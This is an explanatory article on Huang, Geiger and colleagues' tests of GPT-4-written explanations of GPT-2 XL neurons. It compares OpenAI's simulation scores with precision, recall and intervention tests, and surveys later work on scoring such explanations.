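# Huang, Geiger and colleagues' tests of GPT-4's explanations of neurons

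## The explanations that were tested and the scores they had been given

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested short English phrases that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had written to describe neurons, the small computing units inside an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They chose phrases that had scored highly under OpenAI's own method, then checked whether a neuron responds to the text its phrase describes and whether changing neurons changes the model's output as the phrases imply. The phrases did poorly on the first check, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. On the second, picking neurons by their phrases worked about as well as picking them at random on most tasks.

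Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger, Karel D'Oosterlinck, Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts all worked at Stanford University. Geiger also belonged to the Pr(Ai)²R Group, and D'Oosterlinck to Ghent University and the research institute imec. The five posted their paper online in September 2023 and presented it that December at BlackboxNLP, a workshop in Singapore on analyzing and interpreting neural networks for language.

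### Neurons, activations and layers

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word (GPT-2 XL splits "Ubuntu" into "Ub" and "untu"), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In between, it holds a list of numbers for each token, which a stack of layers revises in turn. Each layer in a GPT model has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), then works on each token's list separately.

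A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one unit in an MLP layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result is a single number for each token, called the neuron's activation. The curve f keeps most negative sums close to zero and leaves large positive sums almost unchanged, so a typical neuron's activation is near zero on most text and higher on some of it. Researchers say that the neuron "fires" when its activation rises, and they try to explain neurons in the hope that the tokens on which a neuron fires share something a person could name.

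GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives its size as 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in all. Researchers had long inspected neurons by hand, reading the texts on which each one fired. This was impractical for so many neurons, and OpenAI also had in mind networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, so it proposed using another language model to do the work.

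### How OpenAI wrote and scored the explanations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* on May 9, 2023, along with an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. They called the method's three steps explaining, simulating and scoring.

For the first step, the team ran GPT-2 XL over a large number of 64-token excerpts from its training data (60,000, according to Lee and colleagues) and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, the team picked five excerpts with the highest activations. They showed GPT-4 a few worked examples of the task, followed by the excerpts as a list with one token and its activation on each line. GPT-4 replied with a short phrase. Typical replies were "days of the week", "color-related words" and "years, specifically four-digit years".

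OpenAI's team deliberately used only top excerpts. The team found that adding more excerpts hardly raised the scores and that adding weaker activations lowered them, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* by Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), who later reused OpenAI's activation data.

In the second step, GPT-4 receives the explanation and some new excerpts, without the activations, and estimates how strongly the neuron fires on each token. If the explanation is "days of the week", GPT-4 should give a high number to "Wednesday" and a zero to "tennis".

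The third step compares the estimates with the real activations. The explanation score is the correlation between the two. Writing sᵢ for the simulated activation on token i, aᵢ for the real one, and s̄ and ā for their averages:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

A score of 1 means that the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and a score of 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Suppose a neuron fires only on "Wednesday" in the sentence "She plays tennis in town every Wednesday evening". An estimate that is positive on "Wednesday" and zero elsewhere scores 1, even if it is far too low, because correlation disregards scale. If the estimate has the same value on "evening", the score drops to about 0.65. In practice, the calculation covers several hundred tokens at once.

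GPT-4 both writes the phrase and interprets it, and no human judgment enters the score. One copy of the model could therefore write phrases that another copy decodes well but that mean little to a person. The OpenAI team checked for this and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).

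The procedure is still in use, with different models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the simulation score as one of its four metrics, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator. The explanations there describe sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. These features are directions in a model's activations that a second network has learned to pick out.

### Why the scoring texts were half top and half random

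The score depends on which excerpts are used to calculate it. Random excerpts show how a neuron behaves on the text the model ordinarily processes, but most neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, the chance that it fires anywhere in ten random excerpts, which contain 640 tokens, is only about 6 percent. When it doesn't fire, there is almost nothing to predict, and if the real activations do not vary at all, the formula divides by zero.

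OpenAI scored the explanations using top-and-random sampling. According to Huang and colleagues, each neuron's score came from ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five drawn at random. The top five ensure that the neuron fires in some of the excerpts, and the random five lower the score of a simulator that predicts firing everywhere.

Atkinson and Feucht's second reason concerns polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. No short phrase can cover everything such a neuron does. But its strongest activations may all belong to one concept, so a score that gives them extra weight can show whether the method would work without polysemanticity. Top-and-random sampling is therefore partly a test of the method under favorable conditions, and less a measure of how well a phrase describes all of the neuron's behavior.

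*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) adopted the protocol and met the same tradeoff. It used the mixed sample for its main results because its samples were equally small, at 640 tokens, though it calls random text the better test when there is enough of it. Its scores on random text alone were much lower, and it notes that the OpenAI team had found the same with neurons. The scores that follow come from the mixed sample, which yields higher scores and gives extra weight to the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly.

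### The scores

OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of its explanations scored poorly, and Pichat and colleagues give the average score as 0.15. The score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations, so at 0.15 a straight-line fit to the simulated activations accounts for about 2 percent (0.15 squared) of the variation in the real ones.

Scores fell from the early layers to the late ones. They also fell steeply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models, which is a problem because the method is meant for them. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. It raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the explanation in light of the neuron's activations on them, by using a stronger model as the explainer, and by training the explained model with a different activation function. People still wrote better explanations than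 GPT-4, though Pichat and colleagues note that human explanations scored low too.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the prompt's format was causing the low scores. They tried four simpler formats on ten randomly chosen neurons from each layer, with GPT-4 again writing the explanations. They had to use a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator, because scoring requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers and outsiders could not get those from GPT-4. OpenAI's original format averaged 0.121 and the new ones averaged between 0.119 and 0.124. These differences are too small to mean anything, so the prompt's format does not explain the low scores.

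One of the OpenAI team's own experiments suggests that the neurons themselves contribute to the low scores. The team searched for directions (weighted combinations of a layer's neurons) by adjusting the weights until GPT-4 could explain the combination well. Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.718 for such directions in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions because the search optimized that score, but it does suggest that the same explainer and simulator can do much better with units other than individual neurons.

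OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that, in GPT-4's judgment, the explanation covers most of what the neuron does where it activates most strongly. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 such neurons, the top 0.6 percent. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI called most of its well-explained neurons "not very interesting".

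The interesting neurons tended to depend on context. Pichat and colleagues list several from OpenAI's collection. One fires on "had" in hypothetical sentences about how things could have gone otherwise, another fires on "together" only after "get", and a third fires where the next word is likely to be "from", whatever the current word is. An explanation that mentions only the word is too broad for neurons like these, and the OpenAI team had already noticed overly broad explanations in its own results.

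Huang and colleagues drew the neurons for their first test from the group with scores of 0.8 and above, where the explanations were most likely to hold up.

### What OpenAI said the method could not do

OpenAI published the method's limitations along with its results. A short phrase may not suit a neuron with complicated behavior, either because the neuron is polysemantic or because it tracks a single concept that people have no word for. The method also doesn't explain the mechanism that makes a neuron fire. An explanation describes a correlation found in ordinary text, and even a high-scoring one "could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts", meaning text unlike the training data. This limitation matters because people often look inside a model to learn what it will do in an unusual situation.

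The remaining limitation is that the method describes a neuron as a function of the input text and leaves out its downstream effects. OpenAI's example is a neuron that fires on periods. It could be signaling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. "Periods" would be a correct explanation in both cases, even though the neuron would be doing different jobs. The OpenAI team devised a score based on altering a neuron's output, but it took a lot of computation, and the team relied mostly on correlation.

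### Encoded and used

The period neuron illustrates a more general distinction between encoding information and using it, which Huang and colleagues take from Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 paper on the pitfalls of analyzing individual neurons. A model encodes information if an observer could read it off the activations, and uses that information if those activations affect the model's output. The needle of a car's temperature gauge encodes the engine's temperature, but pushing the needle down does not cool the engine. Similarly, a neuron might fire on every year in a text and on nothing else while the later layers ignore it.

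Huang and colleagues use a different test for each property. The observational mode tests encoding by checking which text the neuron fires on. An explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" implies that the neuron fires on mentions of those years and on no other text, so a researcher can collect strings of both kinds and see whether it does. The intervention mode tests use by changing the neuron's activation. GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If the model relies on a neuron to represent the year, then giving that neuron the value it had on a sentence about 2000 should change the answer to 2001.

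Only the first test checks something OpenAI had claimed for the explanations, since OpenAI had said that its method left out downstream effects. The case for the second depends on how people want to use explanations. Huang and colleagues mention safety assessments, bias detection and model editing. Someone who edits the neurons labeled "years" to change how a model handles years, for example, needs those neurons to affect the output. OpenAI also hoped to eventually interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment.

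Huang and colleagues thank William Saunders and Henk Tillman, both of the OpenAI team, for discussing the evaluation framework with them. According to Bills and colleagues' list of contributions, Saunders came up with the original simulation and scoring method, and Tillman ran the main experiments on revising explanations.

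## Does the neuron fire on what the explanation names?

Checking an explanation against a neuron requires first deciding which pieces of text the explanation covers. The phrase "years between 2000 and 2003" refers to four years, but a language model receives only strings such as "2001". Huang and colleagues therefore treat an explanation's meaning as a set of strings. Here the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with every other way of referring to one of those years, such as "the year before 2002". The set is infinite, so they test with a short list, such as the four numerals. They also have to choose whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes the end years, and they choose to include them.

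The explanation now amounts to a definite claim: the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no others. With S for the set, Q for the strings in the test and a(q) for the activation on a string q, the claim is:

for every q in Q, a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S

Q must include strings from outside S, such as "pizza" or "$5.75". Without them, a neuron that fired on everything would pass.

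### Precision and recall

A covered string on which the neuron does not fire is a Type I error. A string outside the set on which it does fire is a Type II error. Huang and colleagues measure the two with separate ratios and then combine them:

precision = (strings in S on which the neuron fires) / (strings in S)

recall = (strings in S on which the neuron fires) / (all strings on which the neuron fires)

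F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All counts are over Q. Suppose Q consists of the four numerals, "pizza" and the price, and the neuron fires on everything except "2003". It fires on three of the four covered strings, so precision is 0.75. Only three of the five strings it fires on are covered, so recall is 0.60, and F1 is 0.67.

Other authors swap the names "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, trace the confusion to two ways of framing the problem. Huang's team treats the explanation as a prediction of what the neuron will do. One can equally treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use "sensitivity" for a measure similar to Huang's precision, although in statistics the word normally means recall.

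An explanation can score well on either precision or recall and still be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" is too broad, so it has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. "Dog" is too narrow, with a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, while "pet" scores 1 on both.

### How the team built the test

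Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 top-scoring neurons. For each neuron, they needed strings that the explanation covers to check for Type I errors, and strings on which the neuron fires to check for Type II errors.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a cheaper model than GPT-4, to generate strings that each explanation covers. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, then wrote a sentence containing each one. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", its list included "grateful", "cherish", "neglect" and "forgive". The team ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL and recorded the neuron's activation at the listed word or phrase. If it spanned several tokens, they used the highest activation.

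To find the other strings, the team searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron fires and asked GPT-3.5 which of them the explanation covers. In one example, GPT-3.5 received 20 words and the explanation "color-related words". It picked "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue", but not the other 15, which included "opened", "phoenix", "narrow" and "grandchildren". The team asked only whether each word was "related to" the explanation, a lenient standard that can only raise recall.

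Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated text with existing text. Generated sentences work well for measuring precision, because whoever wrote the prompt knows which concept they contain. They work poorly for measuring recall, because text that wasn't generated for a concept may still contain it, so someone has to label that text.

The team checked the sentences by hand and found over 95 percent of them valid. Most mistakes involved spelling and other properties of a word's form, which GPT-3.5 handles poorly because it receives tokens rather than letters. A short program could check those cases. The team removed the invalid sentences and any ambiguous ones.

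### Results for single neurons

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. The neurons failed to fire on about a third of the strings their explanations cover, and about half of the strings they did fire on lay outside the explanation. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the explanations do carry information about their neurons, though much less than you would expect from their explanation scores. Among these 300, explanations with higher scores did not tend to have a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

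Precision was 0.78 for explanations about the form of words and 0.62 for the rest. The overall average of 0.64 implies that roughly one in eight explanations were about form. These may have scored higher partly because a phrase like "the word 'most'" leaves little doubt about which strings it covers.

Some of the paper's examples show neurons firing on one covered string and not on another that looks just as good:

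| Explanation | The neuron fires in | The neuron does not fire in |
|---|---|---|
| years, specifically four-digit years | "in Cuba in 1959" | "re-entry in 2003" |
| color-related words | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" |
| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" |
| technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots | "Raspberry Pi" | "Ubuntu" |
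| the word "most" and words related to comparison | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" |

In the last row, the explanation mentions comparison, yet the neuron fired where "most" means a majority but not where the word forms a comparison.

### Results for groups of neurons

GPT-4 often gave similar explanations to several neurons in the same layer, so a group of neurons might together track a concept that no single neuron tracks well. To test this, the team fed the activations of N neurons into a linear probe. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and counts the group as firing if the total is above zero. The team fitted the weights on extra sentences. One set of probes used the N neurons whose explanations were closest in meaning to the explanation being tested, and the other used N random neurons from a layer.

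| F1 | 1 neuron, no probe | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Random neurons | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Lead | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Huang and colleagues take the shrinking lead as a sign that the first few neurons already include most of those relevant to the concept. This could explain why the values in the top row rise slowly, but not why those for the random neurons rise from 0.29 to 0.69, which is the main reason the lead shrinks. A random draw of sixteen neurons, 0.25% of a layer, will seldom include the few whose explanations match.

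The probe's own learning is a more likely cause. Adding a probe raises a single random neuron's score from 0.00 to 0.29, although the neuron itself has not changed. The probe can move the cut-off for firing, and can reverse the sign so that low activations count as firing. With 16 neurons, it can also combine many weak signals, even if no single neuron represents the concept. A probe can also get a high F1 without telling the test strings apart. If half of them are covered, a probe that classes every string as covered gets an F1 of 0.67. Huang's team does not report the actual proportion, so it is hard to tell how impressive 0.69 is.

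*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), from which the team took its distinction between encoded and used information, gives a precedent for this worry. Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons in a multilingual model by their relevance to grammatical properties such as number and tense. They gave the top-ranked neurons to two kinds of probe, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of these, one probe did better with random neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. A good result could therefore come from a good probe and be little evidence about the neurons.

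Huang's team used the same kind of probe in both rows, so the lead at each group size still fairly measures how much the explanations help in choosing neurons. With 16 neurons, they help very little. The F1 of 0.73 alone is not evidence for the explanations, since random neurons reach most of that score. Antverg and Belinkov also subtract a probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels to see how much it memorizes, a control that Huang's team does not report.

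### What the neurons fired on instead

In most Type II errors, the neuron fired on text that was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own. A polysemantic neuron would behave this way if GPT-4 had described only one of its concepts.

Other explanations were partly right. Huang and colleagues read 100 explanations with Type II errors and found at least six neurons that also fired on the opposite of what the explanation names. A neuron with the explanation "the word 'below' and phrases related to it" also fired on "above". They examined another neuron in detail, with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". The neuron fired on "drastic", "major" and "enormous" about as strongly as on "negligible",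 "minor" and "tiny". It may well respond to a single concept, the size of a change, while GPT-4's explanation covers only small changes.

A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". Its Type I errors, where the explanation predicted firing that didn't occur, included days that did not come after "on". The explanation is therefore both too narrow and too broad. "What comes after 'on'" might have been more accurate, but it would be hard to infer from a list of sentences about Monday and Tuesday.

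### Whether weak firings should count

The test counts any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI's claim for its high-scoring explanations concerned only a neuron's strongest activations. Those might match the explanation even if the neuron also fires weakly on many other kinds of text.

This objection does not apply to the precision figure. Precision divides by the number of covered strings, which does not depend on the cut-off, so a stricter cut-off could lower the 0.64 but not raise it. On about a third of the covered strings, the neurons had no positive activation at all.

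Recall is more sensitive to the activation cut-off. Huang and colleagues say only that the neuron "activates on" the strings from the corpus, and give neither a minimum activation nor a rule for choosing among them. Weak firings cannot be very common, because otherwise random neurons would have fired on some of the covered words and had an F1 above 0.00. But a search through a large corpus will find even rare ones. If many of the uncovered strings were weak firings, a stricter cut-off would raise recall above 0.50. The "small or minor changes" neuron shows that at least some Type II errors are strong firings, but the published figures are not enough to determine how many.

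Later work gives some reason to think that explanations fit strong activations better than moderate ones. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared descriptions of neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 based on each neuron's top activations with descriptions based on its weights. A language model judged which description better explained a given firing. The descriptions based on weights had their largest lead on a neuron's 100th to 500th strongest activations, where they won 63 to 69 percent of the comparisons.

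The same team adapted Huang's test so that a neuron passes if its average activation is significantly higher on 40 texts that fit a description than on 40 that do not. This avoids the arbitrary cut-off at zero, but it is a much weaker requirement. A neuron can pass easily even if it fires on only half of the matching texts, or if it also fires on many unrelated concepts.

Type I errors can occur because the explanation is too broad or because the unit itself is unreliable. To separate these causes in sparse autoencoder features, Tian and colleagues left out descriptions. They showed a language model texts on which a feature fires and asked for similar ones. Most features fired reliably on the new texts, but of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of their new texts. Human raters found 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate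 a feature indistinguishable from real examples, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the texts. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which the team attributes to descriptions that were too general and imprecise. Both causes could contribute to the Type I errors for GPT-2 XL's neurons.

### Is English the right medium?

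Huang and colleagues argue that part of the problem is that the explanations are written in English, which is ambiguous. GPT-4's explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could mean that the neuron fires only on periods, or that it fires on question marks too but mostly on periods. Over 30 percent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is also ambiguous. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might include all Italian food, or only the ingredients of pizza. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" might mean every word that starts with those letters, or every negative prefix, including "un" and "in".

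This vagueness is useful in conversation because it lets people say a lot in few words, and they can ask for clarification when a misunderstanding matters. Readers of a stored explanation can't ask what it meant. Explanations could be restricted to a more exact subset of English, but readers would then need training to interpret them. The team suggests that it may then be better to choose a medium that already has exact rules, such as a programming language. Atkinson and Feucht also complain that many of the best-performing explanations are extremely vague.

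But vagueness cannot account for most of the errors in the test, because the team had removed the ambiguous sentences and no reading of "below" includes "above". An exact language would make such mistakes easier to catch, but GPT-4 would be no less likely to make them.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) puts the proposal into practice. Its notation has one symbol for an exact string, one for all the forms of a word and one for a category of meaning. These can be combined and restricted to a context. A feature that fires on variants of "expected to" is written as `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`. For sparse autoencoder features in two small models, descriptions in this notation were about as accurate as English ones, and were shorter and more consistent. When the explaining model was given different samples of a feature's activating text, it produced an identical description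 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent and 0 percent for two methods that use English.

The notation was also easy to learn. In one study, 24 AI experts read a description and wrote phrases that should activate the feature, plus one near miss that should not. After a short introduction and one example, they did as well or better with the notation on 9 of 12 features. This suggests that experts, at least, don't need special training to use a formalism.

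The notation still relies on English words to name categories of meaning, however, and it can be unclear what those words cover. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians. The category "musician" wrongly suggests that it would fire on "guitarist". For a feature that fires on days of the week in full sentences, an English description worked better, because the category alone led people to write just "Monday" instead of a full sentence.

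How exact an explanation must be depends on its use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) chose English because it is expressive and anyone can read it. They train one model to describe another model's activations in a few paragraphs, and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions often get details wrong, so the team reads them for recurring themes and checks those by other means. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. A loose description was enough here because it only had to show the team where to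 look. But someone who uses explanations to choose which neurons to edit needs to know exactly what each phrase covers.

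## Why a high score can go with a poor explanation

Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations that had all scored at least 0.8. The explanations had an average F1 of only 0.56, and within this group the correlation between score and F1 was −0.1.

The correlation of −0.1 between score and F1 is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Every neuron in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two measures hardly varies. Among professional basketball players, for example, height is a poor guide to who scores the most points, though it has a lot to do with who becomes a professional. With 300 neurons, −0.1 is also hard to distinguish from zero. Explanations that score 0.9 may well have a much higher F1 than those that score 0.2, but Huang's team tested none that scored so low. The low F1 of the group as a whole still needs explaining.

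### An error that ten excerpts seldom reveal

Huang and colleagues see no contradiction between the two results, and they give an example to show why. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". If a test contains the two years equally often, precision is 0.50. Of the ten excerpts behind OpenAI's score, the top five contain "2000", which a simulator with this explanation will get right. The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up somewhere in the ten. If a fraction p of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is:

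1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When p is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of the time, the simulator can match the neuron perfectly and earn a score of 1. The precision test doesn't depend on this luck because it draws its strings from the explanation, so about half of them would be "2001".

The argument assumes that the top five excerpts never contain "2001". This is doubtful when the numbers are years, since a text that mentions one year often mentions the next. If one in ten excerpts with "2000" also contained "2001", the chance that at least one of the five would contain "2001" would be 41 percent. The argument works best when text matching the wrong part of an explanation rarely appears near text matching the right part.

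Even if "2001" did appear once, the score would fall only a little. If "2000" occurs once in each top excerpt and the simulator predicts the same activation for both years, one "2001" among the 640 tokens lowers the score from 1 to 0.91, two lower it to 0.84, and three bring it below 0.8. The explanation could therefore stay in OpenAI's top group even if its error showed up twice.

The example concerns only precision, but similar reasoning applies to recall. If a polysemantic neuron's top five excerpts all belong to one concept and its other concept is rare, the five random excerpts will usually miss the rare concept too.

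### Correlation or sampling?

The example shows that a bad explanation can get a high score, but not how often this happens or which part of the procedure causes it. Oikarinen and colleagues investigated this for 18 measures of explanation quality. They took labels that correctly marked where a neuron's concept was present, damaged them, and checked whether each measure's score dropped.

Their missing-labels test removes a random half of the labels to mimic an explanation that is too narrow. Their extra-labels test adds false labels to random inputs until the number of labels doubles, to mimic one that is too broad. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a drop counts if it exceeds 0.001. To pass, a measure's score must drop in more than 90 percent of cases on each test, both for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match their concept exactly. The table gives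 the share of cases in which the score dropped for real neurons.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.83% | 60.26% |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% |
| Precision alone | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Recall alone | 98.66% | 0.00% |

The sampling is at fault, because correlation passes when the inputs are a uniform sample and fails when half of them are top activations. The reason is the same as in the "2001" example. The top-and-random samples had 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. If 0.1 percent of all inputs have false labels, 25 random inputs include one only about 2.5 percent of the time. Sampling so heavily from the top makes correlation behave more like recall, which never drops when an explanation becomes too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why explanations with very high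 scores did so poorly on F1.

They note that researchers can still oversample top activations if they give the random inputs more weight in the calculation to correct for it. This correction removes the bias on average, but it cannot reveal an error in an individual explanation if none of the sampled texts expose it.

Testing an explanation only on random text can also hide errors, because most units rarely fire. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on rare mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If a random sample contains neither, the explanation "Socrates" appears perfectly accurate, because "does not fire" is the correct prediction for every text.

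The generated sentences that Huang's team used to measure precision avoid this problem. Oikarinen and colleagues approve of how the team combined them with corpus text, but criticize the team for not justifying its choice of F1 or comparing F1 with other measures.

F1 passes both of their label tests, but it may not be the best measure. In another experiment, they checked how reliably each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, using neurons whose concepts they already knew, mostly from the output layers of models. Correlation with uniform sampling scored 0.88 out of 1, F1 scored 0.81, and correlation with top-and-random sampling scored 0.66. Continuous measures generally did somewhat better than binary ones, probably because reducing an activation to "fires" or "does not fire" loses information and no single cut-off suits every neuron. Neurons in the middle of a network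 may behave differently from those at the output, so the exact ranking of the measures is less certain than the results of the two label tests.

Even with perfect sampling, the explanation score and Huang's precision would not always agree. Correlation over a corpus weights each string by how often it occurs, while the precision test counts every string on its list equally. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but not on "2001", and "2001" is ten times rarer. The explanation "years 2000 and 2001" would then have a correlation of about 0.95 and a precision of 0.50 on a list split evenly between the two. Correlation measures how well the explanation predicts the neuron on ordinary text. Precision matters more to someone who takes the explanation literally or wants to know what the neuron will do on unusual text.

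### A rule that ignores the explanation

Top-and-random sampling also lets a rule that ignores the explanation score higher than GPT-4's simulations, which matters most for low scores. Chen's October 2026 preprint, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested such a rule on 400 neurons from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL release. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top excerpts first. The rule predicts activity on every token of those five excerpts and none on the rest, whatever the explanation or the text. It averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

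Chen picked the neurons before looking at any scores, so the sample is not limited to high scorers. But Chen came up with the rule after seeing the data, which probably makes the rule look better than it is. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used that order as Chen did.

The rule works because the score pools the tokens of all the excerpts into one correlation. A neuron's average activation is higher in its top excerpts than in random ones, so a predictor can score above zero just by predicting higher activations for the top excerpts. A predictor that gives every token in an excerpt the same value can score at most 0.288 on average. Subtracting each excerpt's average leaves nothing of the rule's predictions, but Chen found that GPT-4's simulations still correlate with the real activations at 0.143. GPT-4 therefore gets some information about individual tokens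 right, even though its overall score is lower than the rule's.

A score of around 0.2 is hard to interpret because a rule that uses no information about the neuron's concept can reach it. Chen recommends reporting each explanation's score alongside the best score such a rule can get.

The rule would score only about 0.09 for a neuron that fires on just one token in each top excerpt, like the imaginary "2000" neuron, so simulations that score above 0.8 are almost certainly predicting the right tokens within the excerpts. For the neurons that Huang and colleagues tested, the more likely problem is text that the excerpts left out.

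### Treating an explanation as a classifier

Researchers have since moved toward simpler scores that measure whether someone with the explanation can tell text that activates a unit from text that doesn't. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, introduced two such scores in July 2024 for sparse autoencoder features. It gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it can get a high simulation score even if the simulator marks every "stop" as activating the feature.

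Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed the idea further. They argue that a feature is silent on almost all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes down to whether it fires at all. The two scores work as follows:

- **Detection:** a language model reads the explanation and some excerpts, and decides which excerpts activate the feature.
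- **Fuzzing:** the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

Detection doesn't require the model to find the exact token. Fuzzing does, but an explanation that names a common word and leaves out its context can still score well on it. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

Detection and fuzzing also cost much less than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 excerpts per feature, the team estimates that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation. The lower cost makes it affordable to test more excerpts, including ones with weak activations. The team tested each feature on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. Explanations written only from top activations became less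 accurate as activations weakened, which scoring only on top activations would not have shown.

The new scores, fuzzing and detection, correlate with human ratings about as well as simulation scores do. People rated how well 81 explanations fit the text, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Detection and fuzzing would still usually miss the "2001" error. If 0.1 percent of excerpts contain "2001", a random sample of 100 non-activating excerpts has only about a 10 percent chance of including one, and that excerpt would add only one wrong answer out of 200. EleutherAI itself called randomly sampled counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". It also had a model write ten texts that should activate a feature according to the feature's explanation, which is close to how Huang's team measured precision. For a significant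 fraction of the 300 explanations tested, the model's texts did not activate the feature.

Testing only whether a feature fires also ignores how strongly it fires. Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial features and gave each a correct explanation and a false one. The false one swapped what activates the feature strongly with what activates it moderately. Scores of the detection and fuzzing type were higher for the correct explanation on at most 22 of the 80 features. With Zhang and Wang's own method, which has a model rank three texts by expected activation, the correct explanation scored higher on all 80.

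### Shortcuts in stored fuzzing data

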